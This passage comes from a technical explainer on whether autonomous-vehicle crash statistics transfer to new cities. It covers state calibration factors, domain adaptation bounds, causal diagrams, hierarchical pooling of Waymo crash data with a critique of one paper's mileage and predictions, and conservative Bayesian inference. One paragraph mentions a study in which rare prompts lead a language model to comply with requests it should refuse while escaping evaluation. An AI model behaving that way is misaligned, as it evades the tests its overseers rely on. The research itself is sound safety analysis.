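| Alabama | Rural two-lane roads | 1.39 |
| Anchorage, Alaska | Urban intersections | 1.48 to 4.65 |

The fairest comparison is between roads of the same type. On rural two-lane roads, the factor was 0.54 in the flatter parts of Arkansas and 1.39 in Alabama, so Alabama had about 2.6 times as many crashes for the same traffic and design. Some of that gap exists because local police in Arkansas did not always forward their crash reports to the state. The studies also covered different years.

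Anchorage's factors are the least certain, since they come from one year of data and at most 30 intersections of each type. But the researchers gave plausible reasons why the difference could be real, including frequent crashes with animals, an unusual mix of vehicles and the weather. Researchers studying urban roads in Alabama got factors as low as 0.08, which they considered unreliable because there were too few crashes.

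A single factor for a whole state can also average over large differences between conditions. Arizona's overall factor was 1.08, close to perfect transfer, but it was 1.59 on the tightest curves and 1.02 on the gentlest. It was 1.29 on roads with at most 2,500 vehicles a day and 0.93 on those with more than 5,000. An analyst who multiplied the rate for every condition by 1.08 and then reweighted to an area with many tight curves would predict too few crashes.

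The differences between places are larger when the categories are broader. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, found that human drivers had 2.4 injury crashes per million miles on Atlanta's freeways and 0.7 on Phoenix's. According to Waymo, drivers on surface streets in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate in Boston. Police rarely miss a fatal crash, so poor records can't explain much of that gap. But "surface street" covers many kinds of streets and speeds, so part of the gap must come from differences in that mix.

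These results probably overstate the problem for an automated system. Some of the variation between places comes from how much people there speed, drink or use their phones, whereas an operator uses the same automated driver in every city. Waymo's overall injury rates have varied much less between cities than the human benchmarks. But other people's driving still affects the system, most obviously when they rear-end its cars.

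An operator could calibrate its predictions as the states do, but it would need far more local driving than the method is meant to require. The manual recommends using sites that together have at least 100 crashes a year. At the invented city's predicted rate of 0.95 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 105 million miles there to have 100 of them, and Waymo has not driven that far in any city. After 10 million miles, the fleet would have nine or ten, and chance alone could easily produce an apparent calibration factor of 0.6 or 1.4.

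Past launches offer an easier way to test reweighting. Waymo could predict its injury rate in Atlanta from the rates it measured under each condition in the other four areas, then compare the prediction with the actual rate. A single test would be weak. If Waymo predicted 5.8 crashes over Atlanta's 8.6 million miles, as its average rate implies, and the true rate were twice as high, the test would detect the error only about 61% of the time. Repeating the test for every new city would show how far off the predictions usually are, which can't be learned from the standard error of a single prediction.

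How much such errors matter depends on the safety claim. The upper end of the interval for the invented city is 1.35 injury crashes per million miles. If the human benchmark were 4.0, that rate would stay below it even when multiplied by a calibration factor of 2.9, which is larger than any in the table outside Anchorage. With a fixed threshold of 1.0, the central prediction of 0.95 would rise above the limit if the conditional rates were 6% higher than in the source city.

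## What does domain adaptation theory guarantee?

Reweighting gives the right crash rate for a new city only if the rate in each condition is the same as in the old one. Domain adaptation theory, a branch of machine learning research, studies what can be proved about a model trained on one kind of data and used on another. Its standard bound is true but far too loose to be much use for crashes. An argument based on how much more frequent each condition becomes gives better numbers, as long as the new city has no conditions that the old one lacked.

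### The divergence bound

The standard bound comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010). It concerns predictors that give yes-or-no answers, such as whether a camera image shows a pedestrian. A predictor's error in a city is the share of images there that it gets wrong. For every predictor *h* of a given type,

**ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d + λ**

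The target error is at most the sum of the source error, half the divergence between the two cities' images, and the error of the best single predictor for both cities.

| Term | Meaning for two cities | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| ε_S(h) | Share of source images that the predictor gets wrong | Labeled source images |
| ½ d | Largest gap between the cities in how often any two predictors of this type disagree | Unlabeled images from both cities |
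| λ | Source error plus target error of the predictor for which that sum is lowest | Labeled images from both cities |

An image is labeled if someone has recorded the right answer for it. The proof compares *h* with the best joint predictor. In the target city, *h* can be wrong only where the joint predictor is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ *d* higher in the target city than in the source city, where they disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding up these errors and ½ *d* gives the bound.

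Nobody can measure λ without labeled target data, and it can matter even when two cities look identical. Suppose one city is in Texas and the other is in California, and a predictor decides whether the car has to stop. In each city, one image in 10,000 shows an oncoming school bus on an undivided four-lane road. The car has to stop for the bus in Texas but not in California. A predictor that gives identical images the same answer will get each of these images wrong in one of the two states, so λ is at least 0.0001. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes more generally that reducing the divergence may not be enough when no predictor does well in both places.

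A developer could remove this error by telling the predictor which state it is in. But no input from Texas would then match any input from California, so ½ *d* could rise to its maximum of 1. At that value, the bound would not rule out an error rate of 100%, even though the predictor had become more accurate.

Analysts can estimate the divergence by training a second program to tell the two cities' images apart. If the best such program misclassifies 10% of the images from each city, ½ *d* is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. The program may rely on palm trees or the color of street signs, which have little to do with safety.

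### Why the bound says little about crashes

To apply the bound to crashes, an analyst can treat each mile as a trial and an injury crash as an error. Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is then an error rate of 0.00000067. The bound's other two terms are not scaled to such small numbers.

Half the divergence is never larger than the total variation distance *D*, which measures how much the tests differ from real driving. If an analyst knows only that *D* is 0.05, the bound allows a failure probability of 0.05 per mile, even when λ is zero. That is 50,000 crashes per million miles, about 75,000 times Waymo's rate. To guarantee a rate below the average human benchmark of 3.77 crashes per million miles, *D* would have to be at most 0.0000031, so the two exposure mixes could differ by only about three miles in a million.

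A better proof would not remove the problem, because if 5% of miles in the target city are in a condition that the source city never had, the system could crash on every one of them without contradicting the source record. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a similar case for language models. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, an evaluation on a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred. Adding those prompts changes the mix by only 0.00000001, which is too little to detect with any practical estimate of *D*.

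Estimating the divergence from a sample also adds an error term. For very simple predictors, with a VC dimension (the standard measure of flexibility) of 10, Ben-David and colleagues' formula gives about 0.07 for this term alone, using a million images from each city and 95% confidence. Reducing it to one in a million would take about 12 quadrillion images from each city.

The bound becomes more useful if the analyst can set an upper limit on the crash rate in every condition. If each condition has the same crash rate in both cities, and no rate is above 20 crashes per million miles, a distance of 0.05 can add at most 0.05 × 20 = 1 crash per million miles. But the limit has to hold even in the conditions with the least evidence, so most of the safety argument would depend on justifying it.

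### Limiting the ratio instead of the difference

Suppose the conditional rates are the same in both cities, and no condition is more than *k* times as frequent in the target city as in the source city. With *p* and *q* again as a condition's shares of source and target miles, and *r* as its crash rate, *q* is at most *k* × *p* in every condition, so

**target rate = Σ q × r ≤ Σ k × p × r = k × source rate**

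In the earlier reweighting example, *k* is 3, the ratio for rain, so the source rate of 0.62 crashes per million miles gives a limit of 1.86. Reweighting gave 0.95. The limit is higher because it covers the case where all the crashes happened in rain.

But the argument doesn't require crash counts for each condition, so it works for crashes that are too rare to sort by condition. Waymo's cars have had three crashes with serious injuries in 271.3 million miles, so their true rate is at most 0.029 per million miles at 95% confidence. If *k* were 3 for a new city, Waymo could claim before driving there that its rate would be at most 0.086 per million miles, about half the human benchmark in Austin.

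This result depends on the conditional rates being the same in the new city. If they could be up to 2.6 times as high there, a ratio like that between Alabama and Arkansas for human drivers on rural two-lane roads, the limit would rise to 0.22, above Austin's benchmark of 0.17.

Defining conditions more narrowly makes it more plausible that their crash rates carry over to the target city, but it never lowers *k* and can raise it. In the example, rain on dense streets makes up 1% of source miles and about 9.7% of target miles. Treating it as a separate condition raises *k* from 3 to 9.7 and the limit from 1.86 to about 6 crashes per million miles. If every camera image were its own condition, almost none of the target city's images would have occurred in the source city, so *k* would be infinite.

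A single new condition has the same effect. If the source city has no snow and the target city has any, the ratio for snow has zero in its denominator. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, handle this by splitting off the part of the target that the source never covers. In terms of crash rates, their approach gives

**target rate ≤ k × source rate + share of new conditions × worst rate in them**

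where *k* now covers only the conditions found in both cities. Without any evidence about snow, the worst possible rate is a crash on every mile, so 5% snow again adds 50,000 crashes per million miles. To keep the addition below 0.5 without such evidence, an operator would have to limit snow to one mile in every two million.

Averaging the ratios instead of taking the largest gives a much looser limit. Germain and colleagues use the root-mean-square ratio in one version of the bound. That ratio is only 1.34 in the example, but this version also takes the square root of the source error. The square root of 0.62 in a million is about 0.0008, so the limit comes to about 1,050 crashes per million miles. The largest ratio is therefore better for rare failures, even though it is hard to estimate when a condition is rare in the source city.

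### Similar inputs are not enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines whether any method that learns from labeled source data and unlabeled target data could succeed with fewer assumptions. Covariate shift, which means that the same conditions produce the same outcomes in both domains, doesn't guarantee success when combined with a small divergence, nor when combined with a small λ. A small divergence and a small λ are sufficient together, as the divergence bound shows.

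Their basic example alternates source and target cases along a line. In a driving version, the distance a car can see at an intersection is always an odd number of centimeters in the source city and an even number in the target city. The system handles every intersection in the source city and fails at every one in the target city. Any range of distances contains almost the same share of each city's intersections, so the divergence measured using predictors with a simple cutoff distance would be almost zero. The covariate shift assumption also holds, because no distance occurs in both cities, so the failure rate at a given distance cannot differ between them.

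Suppose a second target city has exactly the same intersections, but the system handles all of them. The source record and the target recordings would be identical in both cases, so the operator could not use them to determine which city it was about to enter. The proof similarly constructs two possible targets with opposite right answers. Any predictor's errors on the two add up to 100%, so every method has at least an even chance of an error of 50% or more on one of them.

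Real roads don't alternate like this, and the theorem doesn't imply that transfer usually fails. It shows that an operator needs a further assumption, such as that crash rates change gradually as conditions change. That assumption is reasonable for sight distance, but less so for traffic signals or local law, where a small visible difference can require the opposite behavior.

Assuming a limit on the frequency ratio also works. Suppose 0.1% of source intersections had been even-numbered, with the same mix as in the target city. The system would have failed at 0.1% of source intersections, and *k* would be 1,000. Multiplying the source failure rate by *k* gives 100%, which is exactly the failure rate in the target city.

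Ben-David and colleagues also show that reweighting can help or hurt even when the available data look the same. In one of their examples, training on reweighted source data reduces the target error from 100% to almost zero, but in the other, where the correct target answers are reversed, it raises the error from zero to almost 100%. An operator would need some target outcomes to know whether reweighting would help.

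More data from the source city would not settle this. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner find that even under very strong assumptions, the total sample needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which most of the sample can be unlabeled target data. For an operator, that would mean recordings from the new city, which are much easier to collect than crash data.

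### Which measurements to repeat in the new city

If data alone can't justify transfer, an operator has to state what it believes about the causes of crashes. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) provides a method for this. The analyst draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, then marks each variable whose mechanism might differ between the two places. Leaving a variable unmarked assumes that it responds to its causes in the same way in both. The analyst then applies rules to determine whether a result is transportable, meaning that it can be calculated for the new place from the old results and whatever can be observed in the new place.

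In their example, researchers run a medical trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If only the age mix differs, the researchers can average the effects for each age group using New York's ages, which is ordinary reweighting. But suppose they have data on language skills instead of age. Skills differ between the cities only because New Yorkers learn languages younger, and skills don't affect the treatment or the outcome. The Los Angeles result then applies unchanged, and reweighting by skills would make it wrong. The skills data could look the same if the cities differed in age instead, so the researchers have to know why the skills differ.

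A small driving diagram might have these arrows:

**street type, rain, local driving habits, the system's own driving → cut-ins**

**cut-ins, rain, the system's own driving → crashes**

The analyst marks street type, rain and cut-ins, because road networks, climate and driving habits vary between cities. Leaving crashes unmarked assumes that the system handles a given cut-in equally well in both cities when the weather is the same. Under this diagram, the operator can reuse its source data on how often a cut-in leads to a crash, in dry weather and in rain. It has to measure again how often cut-ins happen in each kind of weather in the new city, but it can skip street type, which affects crashes only through cut-ins.

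Because the system's own driving is among the causes of cut-ins, the operator needs counts from test cars that run the same system, though a specialist can supervise them. In this invented example, it rains on 10% of source miles and 20% of target miles:

| | Source cut-ins per million miles | Target cut-ins per million miles | Crashes per million cut-ins | Source crash rate | Target crash rate |
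|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 36,000 | 80,000 | 1 | 0.036 | 0.080 |
| Rain | 4,000 | 24,000 | 5 | 0.020 | 0.120 |
| Total | 40,000 | 104,000 | | 0.056 | 0.200 |

The predicted rate of crashes from cut-ins is 0.20 per million miles. An analyst who reweighted for rain alone would predict 0.072, because that leaves out the target city's more frequent cut-ins. A few thousand supervised miles would reveal the difference in cut-in frequency, but confirming the crash rate would take millions.

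The weak point is the assumption that crashes need no marker. Drivers in the new city might follow more closely, so braking for a cut-in would more often lead to a rear-end collision. The analyst would then have to add following distance to the diagram and measure it in the new city. If the analyst suspects a difference but can't name or measure it, crashes need a marker, and the operator has to learn the rate by driving in the new city. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method relies on background knowledge of where the populations may differ. The method also doesn't address sampling error, which is large for crashes.

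### Recent safety guarantees

Newer bounds are tighter, but still not tight enough for crash rates. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) call the classical bounds "often vacuous in practice". (Here ODD refers to a measure of disagreement, not an operational design domain.) They bound the error of one particular model instead of every model of its type. To do this, they train a second model, the critic, to agree with the first on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on target data. The more the two models disagree on target data, the higher the bound on the first model's error there.

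The method gives good estimates on standard classification benchmarks, where errors are common. It assumes that the same rule determines the right answers in both areas and that the critic does not understate the error, which nobody can check without labels from the target area. Even if both assumptions hold, with a million examples from each area and 95% confidence, the method's allowance for sampling error is about 0.0027, or 2,700 errors per million. Reducing that to one per million would take about 7.5 trillion examples from each area.

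Other recent guarantees start from an assumed limit on how much conditions can change. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) multiplies such a limit by a proven limit on how fast a neural network's loss can change as its input changes, but the product is still added to the source error. To be useful for a crash rate, the product would have to be a few millionths, and the second limit would have to cover the whole car and the traffic around it. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses an assumed limit to predict whether a system is about to violate a safety requirement. That limit restricts which failure probabilities the method can certify. If the limit is a total variation distance of 0.05, for example, no method can guarantee a failure probability below 0.05 from the old data alone.

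Two papers from 2026 conclude that safety certificates need fresh data from deployment. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* concerns software that decides which power-grid failures need a detailed check. A certificate based on historical data can fail when a new controller puts the grid under more stress. Reweighting the historical data could correct the certificate only if the analyst knew how much more common the stressed conditions had become, so the paper uses a fresh sample instead.

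*Available Guardrails* (2026) studies classifiers that can decline to answer, and finds that frequency ratios don't help when outcomes change but inputs don't. At a shift severity of 5%, fresh labels restored precision to 0.913, but the classifier then answered only about half as often. At 10%, it stopped answering. Monitoring detected only 11.3% of such shifts within 2,000 checks at a severity of 2.5%.

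Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do give a number for driving in their 2026 work on reusing evidence. In their example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions count as much as about 120 from the new ones. The number depends on an assessor's stated confidence that the new conditions are no worse. The target is a failure rate of one in 1,000 scenarios, which is far above any acceptable crash rate per mile. They have not yet based that confidence on a measured difference between the two sets of conditions, and leave that to future work.

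## How do hierarchical models borrow evidence between cities?

A hierarchical model uses crash records to set how much to discount evidence from other cities. It estimates how much crash rates have differed between cities so far, and the smaller those differences, the more weight it gives to other cities' records when estimating the crash rate in a new one. The arithmetic is simple, but four or five cities are too few to estimate the differences well. A 2026 study that applied this method to Waymo's crashes also has problems with both its mileage and its predictions for new cities.

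### Partial pooling and the credibility weight

In the insurers' count by IIHS, Waymo's cars had two crashes in about 0.6 million miles in Austin, or 3.6 per million, compared with an average of 1.28 over four cities. An analyst could take 3.6 as Austin's true rate, which statisticians call no pooling, or assume that every city has the same rate and use 1.28, which is complete pooling. Two crashes are too few to justify no pooling, but complete pooling would ignore Austin's own record no matter how many miles the cars drove there.

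Partial pooling falls between them. The model assumes that each city's true crash rate is drawn from a common distribution, and that the city's crash count then varies by chance around its true rate. The analyst estimates the mean and the spread of the common distribution from all the cities together. The estimate for any one city is then

**pooled estimate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the common mean**

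**Z = w / (w + K)**

Actuaries call Z the credibility weight. Here *w* is the city's mileage in millions, and *K* is the mileage at which its own record gets half the weight. In general, *K* is the variance of crash rates within a city (for a million miles of driving) divided by the variance of true rates between cities. If crash counts follow the Poisson distribution, the common mean is μ, and the standard deviation of the cities' true rates is a fraction *s* of that mean, this becomes

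**K = 1 / (μ × s²)**

Suppose a new city has 6 injury crashes in its first 5 million miles, a rate of 1.2 per million. Waymo's average over its five areas is 0.67. The pooled estimate depends heavily on the spread:

| Spread between cities, *s* | K, in million miles | Z after 5 million miles | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 88 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 16.5 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 3.0 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

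With a spread of 30%, the model gives a 95% interval of 0.34 to 1.12 for the new city before any driving there. Once the six crashes are included, the interval becomes 0.46 to 1.21. The new city's record alone would give 0.44 to 2.61, so the borrowed evidence mainly lowers the upper limit.

*K* is also the number of miles in the new city that would provide as much evidence about it as the other cities' record does. At a spread of 30%, Waymo's 271 million miles are equivalent to about 16.5 million local miles. Driving another 100 million miles in the same five areas would hardly change that figure, because it would make the estimate of the common mean more precise without making the next city any more like the others.

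For rarer outcomes, almost all of the estimate is borrowed. Waymo's cars have had three crashes with serious injuries, a rate of 0.011 per million miles. With the same 30% spread, *K* rises to about a billion miles, and Atlanta's 8.6 million miles without such a crash would get a weight of less than 1%. Three crashes are too few to tell whether 30% is the right spread for serious injuries, so the analyst would have to take the spread from more frequent types of crash or assume it.

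### Exchangeability

Using one common distribution assumes that the cities are exchangeable, which means that the analyst would make the same predictions before seeing any crash data if the cities' names were swapped. The cities can have different crash rates, as long as the analyst has no reason beforehand to expect a particular city's rate to be higher or lower than the others'.

Treating cities as exchangeable might fairly describe what an outsider knows about Phoenix, Austin and a new city in Texas, but it is clearly wrong for Denver in January, where anyone would expect snow to matter. An analyst can correct some of this by adding measured conditions to the model, such as the share of driving in rain, and treating only the remaining differences as exchangeable. But the analyst can estimate the effect of a condition only if the existing cities differ in it, and none of Waymo's five has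 appreciable snow.

Waymo presumably picks its cities by similar criteria each time, so exchangeability is more plausible for the next city it picks than for one it has avoided.

### Why a few cities say little about the spread

More miles in a city improve the estimate of that city's rate, but the number of cities limits how precisely an analyst can estimate the spread between cities' rates. Even if an analyst knew five cities' true rates exactly and those rates followed a bell curve, a 95% interval for the spread would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. *K* depends on the square of the spread, so the upper end of its interval would be 23 times the lower end. With four cities, it would be 43 times the lower end.

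In real records, crash counts also vary by chance. The estimated spread of Waymo's injury rates between cities was 13%, but zero and 30% are also compatible with the data. The old record could therefore be worth all 271 million miles in a new city if the spread is zero, 88 million if it is 13%, or 16.5 million if it is 30%.

The data can't settle this, so the result depends heavily on the analyst's starting assumption about the spread. With some methods, the assessor doesn't have to describe the whole distribution, only state how confident they are that the new city is no worse.

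Road engineers are in a better position, because they pool crash counts across the many segments of a road network. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026) extends a standard method of this kind to give every segment its own distribution of possible crash rates. Checking an early version against the data showed that it fit poorly in the tail, which led to a better model in which crashes rise less than proportionally with traffic. Four cities are too few to check the tail of a distribution in this way.

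### Priors that discount old data

Clinical researchers have the same problem when they want to reuse data from earlier trials, for instance so that fewer people in a new trial have to take a placebo. One of their tools, the power prior, raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. For crash counts, this means multiplying the old crashes and the old miles by the same fraction. A power of 0.06 turns Waymo's 183 injury crashes in 271 million miles into 11 crashes in 16.5 million. Partial pooling with a spread of 30% gives them the same weight.

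If the analyst fixes the power in advance, the discount stays the same whatever happens in the new city. Other versions estimate the power from the data, so it tends to fall when the old and new records disagree.

A meta-analytic-predictive prior starts from a hierarchical model of the earlier trials and uses its prediction for the next trial as the prior. When there are few earlier trials, this prediction should be wide, because the model includes uncertainty about how much trials differ. A common safeguard is to mix this prior with a vague one. If the new data are unlikely under the prediction, Bayes' rule shifts weight to the vague prior, and the old data lose most of their influence.

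For example, the prior for a new city could put 80% of its weight on a distribution centered on Waymo's average injury rate, with a spread of 30%. The other 20% could go to a much wider exponential distribution whose mean is the average human benchmark of 3.77.

| Injury crashes in 5 million miles | Own rate | Partial pooling alone | Mixture | Weight left on the old cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
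| 6 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 88% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.98 | 1.65 | 39% |
| 15 | 3.0 | 1.22 | 3.02 | 1% |

The last row shows why the mixture is preferable for a safety claim. Fifteen crashes in 5 million miles are a clear sign that something is wrong, but ordinary partial pooling would still give a rate of 1.22 because it treats the new city as one more draw from a group of similar cities.

But the discount works only after the crashes have happened. For serious injuries, it might come too late to be useful. A fleet with ten times Waymo's average rate of serious crashes would have about one such crash in 9 million miles, and a single crash is weak grounds for discarding the old record.

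### Waymo's crashes in four metropolitan areas

Insurers must price coverage for a robotaxi service in a new city before the service has produced any claims there. Doyeon Jang's *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* proposes a hierarchical model for this and applies it to 648 Waymo crashes reported to the federal government between June 2025 and April 2026.

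Most of these crashes were minor. Under the reporting rules in force since June 16, 2025, as summarized in Waymo's release notes, a crash without injuries counts if it did more than $1,000 of damage, if it involved only one vehicle, or if the automated car struck something. Jang's overall rate of 5.59 crashes per million miles is about eight times Waymo's injury rate. It is also more than ten times the rate of liability claims, so Jang warns insurers not to use it as a price.

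Jang estimated that the cars drove about 116 million miles in this period and calculated classical credibility weights for each city:

| City | Crashes | Estimated miles | Own rate | Weight Z | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 million | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 million | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 million | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
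| Austin | 74 | 7.3 million | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply a *K* of about 56 million miles, which is surprisingly high. A count of 74 crashes is reasonably precise, so why should Austin's own record get only 12% of the weight? Jang took the variance within cities from how much crash rates differed between quarters and software versions, and that was far more than Poisson chance would produce. The paper also gives a formula for a simpler model in which the only variation within a city is chance:

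**Z = crashes / (crashes + 1 / spread²)**

With 74 crashes and the paper's estimated spread of 0.38 (on a logarithmic scale), Austin's record would have a weight of 91%. The weight falls to 12% if the analyst treats changes over time and between software versions as noise. There is a good case for doing so when predicting next year's crashes, but the paper gives no mileage by version, and mistakes in assigning miles to versions would also look like noise.

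### A problem with the mileage

Federal crash reports don't include mileage, so Jang took Waymo's total and divided it among the cities by their shares of all the miles driven through December 2025. Phoenix has a large share of those miles because Waymo has driven there the longest, but much more of the driving in the ten months of the study was in newer cities.

The problem is clearest in Austin. Jang's method gives it 7.3 million miles for the whole period, but its total grew by 7.5 million miles in the second half of 2025 alone. The total was 3.22 million at the end of June, according to EVMagz, and 10.72 million at the end of December, according to Waymo.

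Waymo's totals through March 2026 allow a better split of Jang's 116 million miles. The table divides them according to where the cars drove from July 2025 through March 2026.

| City | Jang's miles | Jang's rate | Recomputed miles | Recomputed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 36.4 million | 6.98 | 36.2 million | 7.02 |
| Phoenix | 46.6 million | 2.90 | 33.2 million | 4.03 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 million | 7.23 | 34.4 million | 5.41 |
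| Austin | 7.3 million | 10.15 | 12.2 million | 6.05 |

The highest rate is now 1.7 times the lowest instead of 3.5 times, and Austin no longer looks like the worst city. The spread between cities beyond what Poisson chance explains falls from about 50% of the average to about 23%. If all four cities had the same rate, chance would produce differences as large as the remaining ones only about three times in a million, so these differences are still real. All the recomputed rates may be somewhat too high, because the four cities' miles add up to 119 million for those nine months alone.

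Jang's pooled estimate for Austin, 6.12, is very close to the recomputed rate of 6.05. Heavy pooling pulled an extreme figure, which was mostly a mileage error, toward the other cities' rates. This favors pooling, although pooling made the San Francisco estimate worse.

### Learning which cities are alike

Another part of the study replaces exchangeability with a measure of how similar two cities are. Jang divided seven cities into 5,239 map cells, each about 460 meters across, and described every cell by its roads, land use, population, commuting habits and fatal crashes. A small neural network converts each description into 32 numbers and is trained to make those numbers similar for cells where human drivers crash at similar rates. Averaging the numbers across a city's cells gives a profile of that city, and comparing two profiles gives a similarity score of up to 1.

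The similarity between Austin and Phoenix is 0.91, and between Boston and San Francisco it is 0.87. Among Waymo's four cities, Denver is most similar to Austin, at 0.76, followed by Phoenix at 0.74.

After adjusting for measured conditions, the model then assumes that similar cities have similar crash rates. If Austin's departure from the average were known exactly, a similarity of 0.76 between Austin and Denver would reduce the variance of the prediction for Denver by 0.76², or 58%, but the standard deviation by only about a third. Adding data from Phoenix would hardly help, because Phoenix is so similar to Austin. A company that wants evidence for many future cities would do better to drive in cities that differ from each other.

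To test the approach, Jang left out each city in turn, fitted several models to the other three, and checked what probability each model gave to the actual number of crashes in the omitted city. Each model's score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over the four cities, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| One rate for all cities | −133.2 |
| Partial pooling, cities exchangeable | −28.2 |
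| Partial pooling, similarity by human crash rate | −29.6 |
| Partial pooling, learned similarity | −30.2 |
| Partial pooling, similarity by raw measurements | −30.2 |

Even a model given each city's true rate would score about −14, because any exact number of crashes is improbable. The paper concludes that partial pooling decisively beats "no pooling", but the model it beat is complete pooling, which did badly because it assumes that all cities have the same rate. Based on the other three cities, complete pooling would predict about 345 crashes in Phoenix, where there were 134.

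Much of that failure also comes from the mileage. With the recomputed miles, the score for a single rate improves from −133 to about −43. Partial pooling would probably still score higher, but by far less than the published margin of about 100.

None of the similarity measures did better than assuming that cities are exchangeable, and Jang reports that the ranking of the partial-pooling models changes between runs of the fitting algorithm. To find out how many cities it would take to distinguish the models, Jang simulated cities whose crash rates followed the learned similarity, with about 40 crashes in each. The learned measure needed about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of outscoring the one based on raw measurements.

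Twelve is an optimistic number because the simulation assumes that the learned similarity is correct, and it may not be. The network learns from human crashes, but in Waymo's data the cars' injury rates vary much less between cities than those of human drivers. Two cities that are equally dangerous for human drivers might not be equally dangerous for the system.

Waymo had put driverless cars on the road in at least thirteen areas by September 2026, so the number of cities is no longer the obstacle, but it publishes mileage for only five. Recording forty crashes of the kind Jang counted would take about 7 million miles of driving in each city, or closer to 60 million for forty injury crashes.

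### The prediction for Denver

Before Waymo opened in Denver, Jang's model predicted 0.98 reportable crashes per million miles there, with a 95% interval of 0.20 to 3.9. It predicted 1.18 for Boston and 0.68 for Miami. All three predictions are far below the rate of 5.59 observed in the four existing cities, and nothing about the three new cities suggests that Waymo's cars would crash a fifth as often there.

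The explanation is in how the model builds up a rate. It adds several terms on a logarithmic scale:

**log of crash rate = baseline + conditions + city + software version + city-version interaction**

The baseline is 0.02, which gives a rate of e^0.02, or 1.02, crashes per million miles. The dominant software version, which accounts for about 99% of the crashes, has a term of 1.81. This multiplies the rate by e^1.81, or 6.1, to give 6.2, close to the observed average. The paper's formula for a new city includes the baseline, the conditions and the city but not the software version. Its medians near 1 are therefore predictions for a hypothetical version with a term of zero, which no Waymo car runs.

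Adding the dominant version's term back multiplies the medians by 6.1, to about 6.0 for Denver, 7.2 for Boston and 4.2 for Miami. The intervals can't be corrected in the same way. The crash data determine the sum of the baseline and the version term much better than either one separately, and Denver's published interval is about as wide as uncertainty in the baseline alone would make it. If the prediction is for a future version instead, the median can stay near 1, but the interval has to allow for how much versions differ and would run from roughly 0.08 to 12, too wide to be of much use to an insurer.

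The version term is also suspiciously large. It implies that the dominant version crashes about 14 times as often as the older one and 16 times as often as the newer one. Differences this large more likely come from how the analysis assigned miles to versions than from the software.

Denver also has the narrowest of the three intervals, which is a concern because the model does not account for snow. The network's description of a city includes no weather, and the model's separate weather terms cover only rain and fog. The prediction therefore groups Denver with Austin and Phoenix based on its street grid.

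The missing version term matters most once local driving begins. Jang gives the example of a first million miles in Denver, in which three crashes count as a bad result and raise the estimate from 0.98 to 1.76. At the rate Waymo's cars actually had in the four cities, three crashes would be a good result, because the probability of three or fewer is only about 19%. An insurer relying on the published prediction would therefore be alarmed by an ordinary first million miles. Waymo's crash reports from Denver could soon show which prediction is closer, since the published median implies about 2 reportable crashes over 2 million miles and the corrected median implies about 12.

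## How much new driving is saved by believing the new area is no worse?

Partial pooling needs an estimate of how much crash rates differ between cities, and four or five cities are too few to provide a good one. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) can instead use a no-worse-than belief, a stated probability that the system is at least as safe in the target area as in the source area. The saving shrinks quickly as that probability falls. In the main published example, the new city needs no driving at 100% confidence, about 19 million miles at 99%, and, at 80%, more miles than the first city needed.

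### The worst case over every defensible prior

The prior is the assessor's starting distribution of possible crash rates. When crashes are frequent, the data soon outweigh it. But a fleet may drive for years without a death, so the shape of the prior largely determines the answer. An assessor who chooses that shape for convenience adds assumptions that no evidence supports.

With CBI, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the death rate is below a certain level. Infinitely many priors fit those beliefs. The assessor reports the lowest confidence in the safety claim that any of these priors gives after the driving.

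Zhao and colleagues applied this in their 2020 paper to the claim that a system's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, *p* = 1.09 per 100 million miles. Their invented developer has an engineering goal, ε, of one hundredth of that rate. Before any road testing, the assessor has a confidence θ of 90% that the system meets the goal, perhaps because a simple, separately verified safety system can stop the car. The worst prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal and 10% just above the human rate. After *n* miles without a death,

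**confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]**

With this prior belief, reaching 95% confidence takes 69 million miles, compared with 275 million under the zero-event rule. The whole saving comes from the prior belief. An assessor who started with only 10% confidence in the goal would need 476 million miles. Starting with 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement is a strong assumption, since Waymo's reported 94% reduction in serious crashes is about a seventeenfold improvement.

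### From City A to City B

Now the developer wants to move from City A to City B. The assessor holds the same belief about City A and adds a no-worse-than belief, φ, that the death rate in City B is no higher than in City A. Zhao and colleagues proved that if neither city has had a death, the worst prior has just three points:

| Possibility | Rate in A | Rate in B | Prior probability | If θ = 90% and φ = 80% |
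|---|---|---|---|---|
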